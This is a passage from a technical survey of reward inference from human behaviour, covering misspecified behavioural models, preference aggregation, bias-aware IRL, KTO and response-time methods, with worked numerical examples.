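Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner, a procedure that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy. If the woman who compares the two moon-landing answers always picks the rocket answer, at least three combinations of reward function and planner explain her choices equally well.

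| Explanation | Value of the rocket answer | Value of the other answer | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the answer she values more |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the answer she values less |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks the rocket answer out of habit |

An analyst can explain any policy in at least three ways. The person could be perfectly rational, with a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else. They could be perfectly anti-rational, with the sign of that reward reversed. Or they could have a reward of zero everywhere and act only from habit. The three explanations predict identical behaviour, so more data can't separate them. Observing the person in new environments can remove the ambiguity that remains under a correct behavioural model, but it may not help here. A machine can't protect against this problem by acting cautiously either.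 Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem showing that, for any policy the machine follows, some reward makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help.

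1. A program that describes a planner and a reward can also produce the policy, by applying one to the other. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself.
2. A programmer can build each of the three explanations above from the policy with a few extra lines, so all three are close to the minimum length.
3. Two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward, turn any explanation into its mirror image. The true account of a person's values and biases is therefore about as simple as one in which they want the exact opposite.

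"A few extra lines" depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic explanation would be longer than the three in the table, because it would have to describe every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. They present this only as a conjecture, but the mirror-image problem doesn't depend on it.

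The remedy is to add "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about values or rationality that observation alone can't supply. People constantly attribute goals and mistakes to one another and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. The logit model with a positive β is also a normative assumption, and it rules out the anti-rational explanation.

### Measuring the error in a reward

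If we need a behavioural model, we want small errors in it to cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, set out when this is guaranteed. Let f be the assumed behavioural model and g the person's real one, each turning a reward function into a policy. The person has reward R* and follows the policy g(R*). The analyst looks for a reward R_h such that f(R_h) is the same policy. The model f tolerates g, up to an error of ε, if R_h is always within ε of R*. The definition also requires that f has an error of at most ε when it is the correct model, and that f can produce every policy that g produces.

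The definition needs a measure of distance between rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) only sorted rewards into equivalent and not equivalent, so it treated small and large errors alike. Straight-line distance is no better, because it doesn't reflect how rewards rank policies. A reward and ten times that reward are far apart but rank all policies identically. Two rewards can also be very close but rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, if the first policy's value is 0.01 higher than the second's under one reward and 0.01 lower under the other. The 2024 paper therefore calculates the distance in three steps.

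1. From all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping, or by how they divide reward among an action's chance outcomes, take the smallest.
2. Rescale it to length 1.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and halve the straight-line distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that gives every policy the same value is 0.5 from every other reward. For a single choice among three options, rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 are also 0.5 from rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0, so swapping the top two options already counts as a large error.

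Skalse and Abate then give an exact condition for the logit model. The model works for a person's real way of choosing only if that person acts like a logit chooser with a slightly different reward. Someone who gives a little too much weight to length would meet this condition, and the inferred reward would overweight length by about the same amount.

### How a mild error becomes a large one

A model can predict a person's behaviour closely and still infer the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate prove this for continuous behavioural models, in which small changes in the reward cause small changes in behaviour. However small such a model's errors in predicting behaviour, the error in the inferred reward is not guaranteed to stay under any limit below 1. The logit model is continuous. With β at 1, a person who values A at 0.01 and B at 0 picks A 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite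 preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the predicted behaviour is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference.

Excluding very small rewards doesn't solve this. A person with values of 100.01 and 100 behaves almost exactly like one with values of 100 and 100.01, and none of these values is small. However, the distance measure ignores how much is at stake. It counts confusing two answers that the woman hardly distinguishes as a complete reversal, although she would barely notice the difference.

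Errors in the discount factor can do more harm. In Skalse and Abate's example, a person can go straight to the end or pass through a side room first. Going straight is worth 1, both steps of the detour are worth 0, and the person's discount factor is 0.9. With β at 1, the person goes straight 73% of the time. To explain this, an analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 needs a reward that makes the detour worth 1 less than going straight. The true reward does this, but so does one that gives 1 for going straight, 182 for entering the side room and −200 for leaving it, because 182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0. With the person's real discount factor, the detour is worth 182 − 0.9 × 200 = 2 under this second reward, which is 1 more than going straight.

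This is potential shaping again, which is harmless when the analyst has the right discount factor, because the two large numbers then cancel in the person's real situation too. A better estimate of the discount factor doesn't remove the danger, because if the analyst assumes 0.901, rewards of 1,802 and −2,000 have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove that no error limit below 0.5 can be guaranteed for any two different discount factors, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary far more than the discount factors in this example.

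They prove the same about the transitions. Suppose a robot's floor is slippery, so that when it tries to move right, it is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If leftward moves earn the same amounts with the sign reversed, both rewards produce the same behaviour on this floor. On a dry floor, where only the straight moves occur, the first reward makes going right better and the second makes going left better. An analyst who is wrong about which floor the person had in mind can therefore infer the opposite of the truth. By contrast, a wrong β does no damage by this measure when all the data are of one kind.

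### When better models give better rewards

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) starts with a similarly bad result. When actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a wheel, one can construct for any dataset a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose real reward is very far from the inferred one. This person is made more likely to take exactly the recorded actions, while nearly identical actions remain unlikely. Hong and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because a driver would have to favour a turn of 10.37 degrees over one of 10.36.

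They then look for conditions that exclude such people. If θ* stands for the true parameters of the reward and θ̃ for the inferred ones, they prove that

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

D is the average KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, over the states the person visits. The number c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. The bound requires "strong log-concavity", which means roughly that once an option starts to lose appeal as a parameter rises, raising the parameter further can't make it more appealing again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails.

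Suppose the only unknown is the gap in value between two answers, which lies between −2.2 and 2.2. People pick the better answer 75% of the time, but the model predicts 69%. With c taken as 0.07, the bound limits the error in the inferred gap to about 0.50, and the actual error is 0.30. The bound is much less useful for some other mistakes. If the model assumes a discount factor of 0.91 when the true one is 0.9, with two actions and rewards of at most 1, the limit on D is 4.4, about 500 times the divergence in the first example.

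Hong and colleagues also simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, misjudged the environment or were still learning the task. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the model of the demonstrator. They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The team trained a policy to imitate them, then inferred the position of the pad using a series of behavioural models that mixed this policy with near-perfect play. The inferred position was more accurate when the model contained more of the human policy.

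The test is encouraging but limited. The team improved its model by mixing in the policy that had produced the data, which is possible only when the right answer is already known. The test also had only one unknown, so no shaped reward could be mistaken for the true one. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists in practice, and leave log-concavity mostly unexamined.

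Neither result describes real data directly. Skalse and Abate consider the worst case with unlimited data, and a learning algorithm that favours modest rewards would probably not choose 182 and −200. Hong and colleagues' guarantee is most plausible for a task with a few well-chosen features, such as the position of a landing pad. It doesn't cover a neural reward model, which has billions of parameters and no unique best fit. For chatbots, a more accurate behavioural model may well give a more accurate reward, but this hasn't been proved. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever build a behavioural model free of misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

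Simulations suggest that a wrong model of the human can do a lot of damage even without an adversary. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared a learner that knows what kind of irrationality a person has with one that assumes the logit model regardless. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy far more than changing the kind of irrationality did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks towards a nearby reward because a better one is out of sight. A learner that assumes the logit model treats this as evidence that the nearby reward is almost as good as the better one.

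### Options the person never considered

A behavioural model also includes an assumption about what the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

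If a person overlooks an option only some of the time, a model can still infer the reverse of their true preference. Suppose the shopper would choose the cheap packet 75% of the time when they notice it, but they notice it on only 40% of their visits, so they buy it on 30% of visits. With β at 1, the logit model gives the cheap packet a value 0.85 lower than the expensive one, although its true value is 1.10 higher.

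Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors on four small grids containing lava, where a robot learned from the best demonstration available to a simulated person. They sorted the errors by whether the best demonstration was available to the person, and by how the set of demonstrations the robot assumed the person could choose from differed from the real set. The table shows the average reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real set, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.

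| Best demonstration available to the person? | Robot's assumed set | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some options missing, some wrongly added | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Some options missing, some wrongly added | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the two sets turns one kind of error into the other. A negative loss means that the error happened to help. The average in the last row is high because of a few extreme cases, the worst of which had a loss of 24.7. In such cases the person has only bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the worse route they rejected and wrongly believes they could have taken any of several shorter routes with less lava, so it infers that they like lava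 and long routes.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the last kind of error less likely. IRL for language models already does this by treating a written answer as chosen over every other possible text. The fourth row still applies when the writer couldn't have produced the best answer. The experiments used random sets of options, so they don't show how often people make each kind of error.

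Comparisons largely avoid the problem because the company chose the two options. A contractor judging two finished answers also doesn't have to plan ahead, so a wrong discount factor or a false belief about the environment has less room to distort the choice. These advantages shrink if the contractor reads only the opening lines or judges an answer by where the conversation will go next. Comparisons also don't protect against a consistent taste for length or flattery. Hong et al. and Freedman et al. tested only demonstrations, so the case for comparisons rests on argument rather than a direct test. Comparisons for chatbots also usually come from many people, which introduces another error.

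### Many people treated as one

A reward model fitted to a pool of contractors treats their disagreements as noise in one person's judgements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains what happens if the contractors really want different things. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each answer, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting score that here means the share of comparisons an answer wins against the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated this older result for RLHF.

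The proof is short. Let P(y over z) be the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z, and suppose that every pair is equally likely to come up. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) makes no difference to the fit, which requires

Σ_z 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = Σ_z P(y over z),

where both sums cover all the other answers. The right side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of other answers. The left side is the same total as the model predicts it, and it grows with r(y). An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward.

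Suppose there are three explanations of the moon landing, one about the rocket, one about the astronauts and one about the technical details. Of 100 contractors, 60 always rank them in that order. The other 40 always put the astronauts first, the technical details second and the rocket last.

| Answer | Wins against rocket | Wins against astronauts | Wins against technical | Borda count | Fitted reward |
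|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Astronauts | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Technical | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

People prefer the rocket answer to each of the others by 60 to 40, but the fitted model gives the astronaut answer the highest reward. It predicts that 58% of people prefer the astronaut answer to the rocket answer, when only 40% do. With α at 0.5 and a reference policy that gives both equally often, the trained chatbot would give the astronaut answer 1.84 times as often as the rocket answer.

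This outcome isn't obviously wrong, since 40 people rank the rocket answer last and nobody ranks the astronaut answer last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, though critics say this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. But companies rarely choose this rule deliberately, and small technical decisions can change the winner. If the company replaces each set of votes with the majority's verdict before fitting, as many developers do, the rocket answer comes first.

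The reward also depends on which answers are compared. Without the technical answer, which nobody ranks first, the rocket answer would lead the astronaut answer by 0.41. Adding near-copies of the technical answer favours the astronaut answer, which beats every copy. Language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer, so the reward can depend on how often the model repeated itself.

### Mixed logit and its limits

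Economists have a standard remedy for differences between people, called mixed logit. It gives each person or group its own values and averages the resulting choice probabilities. If group k makes up a share s_k of the population and values the options at v_kA and v_kB, then

P(A over B) = Σ_k s_k / (1 + exp(−(v_kA − v_kB))).

This formula reproduces the votes in the table when the two groups make up 60% and 40% of the population and the gaps in value within each group are large. Mixed logit also avoids IIA for the whole population, because adding a third option can change the odds between the first two, even though each person's choices still satisfy IIA.

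Estimating the groups reliably usually takes several choices from the same person. If contractors judge the same pair twice, people in two firm camps repeat their answer every time, while people who all waver, each picking the rocket answer 60% of the time, repeat theirs only 52% of the time. One label per contractor isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Even with mixed logit, a company training a single chatbot still has to choose how to weigh the groups, and choice data alone can't show whether a one-point gap for one person matters as much as a one-point gap for another.

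*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) averages individual logit probabilities in this way, then examines how well a single reward can fit the result. A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, called its representation, and calculates the reward from those numbers. Dong and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of the model's loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the information lost when the representation doesn't distinguish answers that people judge differently. The second is the error from using one reward for judgements that no single reward can fit.

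In their example, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The three differences in reward around this cycle always add up to zero, but matching the votes would require them to add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. A representation that can't distinguish A from C hides the cycle and predicts an even split between those two answers. With the best possible reward, the loss is 0.057 per comparison either way, but all of it moves from the first term to the second if the representation can distinguish A from C.

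Dong and colleagues conclude that richer representations help with the first term and hurt with the second. On three real datasets, about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a medium-sized representation often had the lowest total loss. The theory alone doesn't explain this, because a reward model with a richer representation could ignore the extra detail and do at least as well as before. Limits on the data, the training or the rewards allowed probably play a part. Their argument does show that a larger reward model can't remove a real disagreement.

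### Learning about a bias by intervening

All the methods so far observe people's choices without trying to influence them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an AI system could learn more by changing what happens to the user. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. A biased user misperceives some results. The AI system sees the choices but not the results or how the user perceives them.

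The first kind of bias is static, which means the user misperceives results at a fixed rate. Suppose a user always recognises a success but takes half of all failures for successes. Two options that succeed 20% and 60% of the time then seem to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed at those higher rates would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of observation can distinguish the two users, and in their simulations several classifiers did no better than guessing. If a user took failures for successes more often than they recognised real successes, the AI system would rank the options backwards.

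The second kind is confirmation bias, where users who expect an option to succeed tend to overlook its failures. Such a user can keep choosing a poor option forever. In one simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

An AI system can expose a user's confirmation bias by making their favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulations, the choices of the two types became at least 90% distinguishable after 16 rounds if the system also forced the user to keep choosing the option. If the system only interfered when the user chose the option freely, reaching that level took 27 rounds, but unbiased users suffered fewer forced failures (about 10 rather than 16). The same test can't reveal a static bias if the user always recognises failures. It is still unknown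 whether watching the user without interfering could reveal confirmation bias.

No humans took part, and Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive for real users. They think AI systems should never fabricate results, and they recommend tests in low-stakes settings, with the user's consent and genuine evidence against the user's belief. For example, a company could show a contractor a real factual error in an answer the contractor had rated highly and see whether they lower the rating.

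Interventions don't overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's result either. The test works because the AI system already assumes that the user is trying to succeed and is either unbiased or biased in one specified way. A user who kept choosing the failing option because they liked it for some other reason would look exactly like a user with confirmation bias.

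## Do more realistic models of choice improve reward learning?

Psychologists and economists have described many ways people's choices depart from the logit model, precisely enough to write into an algorithm. Since a wrong behavioural model can distort the inferred reward, a more realistic one ought to improve it. Researchers have tried modelling people's short-sightedness, dislike of losses, known biases and the time they take to choose. Others have dropped the assumption that every answer has a single score.

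### Temptation and false beliefs

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, yet would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Nobody with a constant discount factor would switch, because a day's delay would always reduce a reward's value by the same proportion. Psychologists describe the switch with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. If k is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. Thirty days earlier, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44.

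In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built this into IRL. In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose k is 1, the café is worth 10, a doughnut is worth 6, and the café is two steps beyond the shop. Five steps before the shop, the café is worth 10/8 = 1.25 to her and the doughnut 6/6 = 1, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café only 3.3.

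Alice is "naive" because she doesn't foresee that she will give in. A "sophisticated" walker with the same preferences does foresee it, and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A walker might also take the longer route because they were heading for a noodle bar and didn't know it was closed. The algorithm therefore considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise, and calculates how probable each one is given the recorded walks.

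In one test, a walker visits the doughnut shop on two trips out of three and takes the long way to the café on the other. An algorithm that models hyperbolic discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. Without hyperbolic discounting, the algorithm infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as noise.

To see whether this inference is sensible, Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people. 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Better support comes from another experiment, in which 120 people rated explanations for single walks. The explanations they rated highest were that the walker was giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Both experiments compare the algorithm's inferences with people's intuitions about others, which may be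 wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behaviour of people who discount future rewards non-exponentially generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the best policy, even if the model of their impatience is correct.

### Learning the bias from data

To correct for a bias, an engineer must know which one is present. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. People readily recognise that the student underestimated the work, but an algorithm that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. The researchers tried to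 learn the bias instead of assuming it.

They trained a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward for each square, and produces a policy. Once it reproduces someone's behaviour, an engineer can hold the network fixed and adjust the reward on a new map until its policy matches what the person did there.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that the network can't separate planner from reward without further assumptions, so the team tried two. In one version, they gave the network the true reward for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. In the other, they gave it no rewards but first trained it to plan optimally, so learning started from the assumption that the demonstrator was nearly rational.

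There were six kinds of simulated demonstrator (optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident), each with and without logit noise. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a program earned when it planned with the inferred reward, averaged over the six kinds.

| Behavioural model | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal, neural planner | 87% | 47% |
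| Assumed logit, neural planner | 75% | 85% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, no rewards known | 87% | 86% |
| Assumed optimal, exact planner | 96% | 48% |

The learned planners did well in both columns, and neither fixed assumption did. But in the last row, an exact calculation replaces the neural network. On demonstrators without noise, this exact planner did better than any neural one, even though it was wrong about five of the six kinds of demonstrator. Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural planner's errors reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it. That holds only for the first column. In the second, an exact planner that allowed for noise would have been a fairer comparison.

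The team also tried learning without the initial training in optimal planning. Optimising the inferred rewards then earned only 3% of the maximum true reward. Yet the network's accuracy in predicting an optimal demonstrator's moves on altered maps rose from 64% to 72%. The network had found a planner and a reward that together fitted the behaviour, even though the reward was useless. Good prediction is therefore not evidence that a richer behavioural model has recovered what someone wants.

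### Why a known bias can be informative

A bias may even help the learner, if the learner knows about it. Suppose a driver has to merge between two cars, and the learner wants to know how much the driver values speed. A driver who plans well ahead merges in the same way however much they value speed. A short-sighted driver pulls out to overtake if they value speed highly and merges normally if they value it less. The short-sighted driver's behaviour therefore reveals more about how much they value speed.

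*Human irrationality* measures how much a learner can infer from drivers with different planning horizons, in a simulation with four possible rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the learner gained 0.3% of the information needed to identify the right reward. It gained 41% when the driver planned five steps ahead, and 50% with three. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested could, at some setting, reveal more about the reward than perfect rationality. The exception was a form of loss aversion.

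These gains depend on a roughly correct model. A learner that wrongly assumed logit noise sometimes did worse than one that ignored the behaviour. In many cases, though, a learner that knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength still did much better than one that assumed logit noise. All the demonstrators were again simulated, each programmed with a single bias, whereas a real person is likely to have several at once.

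### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to explain choices between gambles, makes three claims about how people value outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as what they have now or what they expected. They are loss-averse, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. They are also less sensitive to changes further from the reference point, so the step from $0 to $100 feels larger than the step from $100 to $200.

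In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve to people's choices between gambles for money. For the median participant, a gain of z is worth z^0.88 and a loss of z is worth −2.25 · z^0.88. Winning $100 is worth 57.5 and losing $100 is worth −129.5, which explains why many people refuse a coin toss for $100. Winning $200 is worth 105.9, less than twice as much as winning $100. The full theory also describes how people misjudge probabilities.

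In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted this curve to train language models. KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, only needs each answer to be labelled desirable or undesirable, as a user might do with a thumbs-up button. Its loss has four parts.

1. **The outcome.** Where a gambler wins or loses dollars, KTO uses r = log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]. This is DPO's implicit reward without the factor α.
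2. **The reference point.** This is z, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy, which equals the average of r over the policy's own answers. An answer counts as a gain if training has raised its probability by more than this average. Generating answers to calculate z is slow, so in practice the program estimates it by pairing requests with answers to other requests.
3. **The curve.** The power 0.88 makes training unstable, so the logistic function replaces it. A desirable answer has the value v = λ_D / (1 + exp(−α(r − z))), and an undesirable one has v = λ_U / (1 + exp(−α(z − r))). A higher α (written β in the paper) makes the curve flatten sooner.
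4. **The weights.** λ_D for desirable answers and λ_U for undesirable ones take the place of the 2.25. Training minimises the average of λ − v, where λ is the weight for the answer's label.

Suppose α and both weights are 1, z is 0.2, and training has raised an answer's probability from 20% to 30%, so that r is 0.41. If the label is "desirable", v is 0.55 and the loss is 0.45. If it is "undesirable", the loss is 0.55. The curve flattens away from the reference point, so an answer four units away affects training about a fourteenth as much as one at the reference point. Examples that the policy already handles well therefore have little effect on training, as do those it gets badly wrong, which may be mislabelled.

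### Does KTO model human choice?

KTO did well in its first tests. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a public collection of preferences, by splitting each pair of answers into one desirable and one undesirable example. After KTO, the model solved 53.5% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% after DPO and 39.0% before either method. On general knowledge questions, KTO scored 58.6% and DPO 58.2%.

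In another test, the team trained the model Mistral-7B on ratings from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. GPT-4 rated KTO's answers above the collection's own example answers 65% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. Training KTO on only one answer per request cut the data by 72%, and the figure was still 63%. The margin of error was nearly 4 points, so the test is stronger evidence that KTO works without paired answers than that it is better than DPO.

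KTO also beat DPO when Kim and colleagues later tested their regret-based method. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adapted the curve to robot control. People compare two clips and label each as safe or unsafe. Its method fits the comparisons with the regret model and the safety labels with a KTO-style loss, and it outperformed earlier methods on simulated and real human feedback.

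None of this shows that annotators judge answers as prospect theory describes. Some features of the curve clearly matter to training, since removing the reference point lowered GSM8K accuracy by 4 points and giving the curve a shape closer to DPO's lowered it by 11. But loss aversion, the theory's best-known claim, is absent by default because desirable and undesirable answers both have a weight of 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, except in tasks such as preventing toxic output. This leans the opposite way from the loss-aversion estimate of 2.25, which weights losses more than gains.

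KTO also applies the shape of prospect theory's curve to gains and losses that nobody experiences. An annotator sees an answer on a screen, but r is a change in the language model's probabilities, and the reference point is an average over answers the annotator never reads. The paper's explanations for KTO's success are mostly statistical, such as its tolerance of mislabelled examples. A footnote clarifies that the paper doesn't claim a simple loss function is fully aware of human behaviour.

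### Lowering β when a judgement looks biased

A more direct loan would be to find the judgements that a known bias has affected and trust them less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by giving each comparison its own rationality parameter:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(c(D − D₀))).

Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, D₀ is a threshold, and c sets how sharply β falls near that threshold. One of the paper's examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

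Suppose three out of four annotators choose the biased answer. With β fixed at 1, the reward model scores the biased answer higher by ln 3, or 1.10. Now let c be 10 and D₀ be 0.5, and suppose the language model assigns a D of 0.8 to each biased choice and 0.2 to the sound one. Each biased choice then gets a β of 0.05, and the sound one gets 0.95. The best-fitting reward now scores the sound answer higher by about 2.6, even though most annotators chose the biased one.

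The reversal is possible because β depends on which answer the person chose. If β were the same for both choices, the majority's answer would stay ahead however small β was. But because β depends on the choice, the formula no longer describes how people choose. In the example, the two choices have fitted probabilities of 92% and 47%, which add up to more than 100%. The method is better understood as a way of weighting votes, with a language model setting the weights.

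The team tested it on two sets of questions written to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 usable cases covering 29 biases. The team simulated human annotators' labels by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model then gave the unbiased answer.

| Training | CogBias | BRU |
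|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | about 41% |
| RLHF with fixed β | about 2% | 9–10% |
| RLHF with variable β | 67.6% | 49.2% |

BRU had only 21 test questions, and the gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant. On CogBias, the method worked only for biases that the language model could detect. The share of unbiased answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the language model detected with over 85% accuracy, and by at most one point for the four that it detected at little better than chance.

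Simulation made the task easier in two ways. First, every question had a known unbiased answer, which the team used to choose c and D₀ and to correct the language model's verdicts. Most requests to a chatbot have no such answer. Second, every simulated error came from a textbook bias, whereas real annotators may also prefer an answer for reasons that a language model wrongly labels as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic.

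### What response times reveal

People usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options and keeps a running total. The total drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the value gap, v, while noise pushes it up and down. The person picks A when the total reaches b and B when it reaches −b. The smaller the gap, the longer the total usually takes to reach either boundary.

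The probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)), which is the logit model with β = 2b. The rationality parameter therefore acquires a psychological meaning, since a cautious person sets b high and makes fewer mistakes, but takes longer. The average time is

b · (P(A) − P(B)) / v,

or b² if the options are equally good. The table takes b as 1, with time in the model's own units.

| Value gap | Share choosing the better option | Average time |
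|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 75% | 0.91 |
| 2.2 | 98.8% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Choices hardly distinguish the last two rows. It would take thousands of judgements to tell 98.8% from 99.97% and estimate the gap with any precision, but the average response time nearly halves from the first of these rows to the second. Response times also help to separate β from the scale of value, which choices alone can't do. A person with a gap of 0.275 and a b of 2 would choose the better option 75% of the time, like the person in the second row, but would take four times as long.

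In 2024 Shen Li and colleagues used response times with an algorithm that chooses which pairs to ask about, and it learned from less data than with choices alone. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the idea to previously collected data and to neural reward models. If b is 1, the formula above makes the value gap equal to the average choice (counting A as 1 and B as −1) divided by the average time. People rarely judge the same pair often enough to measure the average time, so the program has to estimate it. The paper's loss function is designed so that small errors in the estimated times have almost no effect on the learned reward.

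"Preference Learning with Response Time" proves that, when rewards are a weighted sum of features, the error in rewards learned from choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. Adding response times makes the error grow much more slowly. Using both also gave more accurate rewards in a test on image pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 pairs. However, the choices and times in this test were simulated by a program that followed the drift-diffusion model exactly.

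Real response times depend on how fast the annotator reads and how long the answers are, as well as on how obvious the choice is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the times, and only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and fits the ranking with the Plackett–Luce model. Each comparison's score is the value of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. An extra item with a score of zero goes last in each ranking, which pushes the value of every chosen option above that of the rejected one.

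Suppose a person makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3, and the reward model estimates reward gaps of 1.7 and 0.5 between the respective options. The probability of ranking the faster choice as the stronger preference is then 0.42. It would be 0.17 if the gaps were swapped, so training favours a wider gap for the faster choice. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry. In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to perform equally well. For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by annotator agreement, so that test provides no evidence about response times.

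### Averaging over people who disagree

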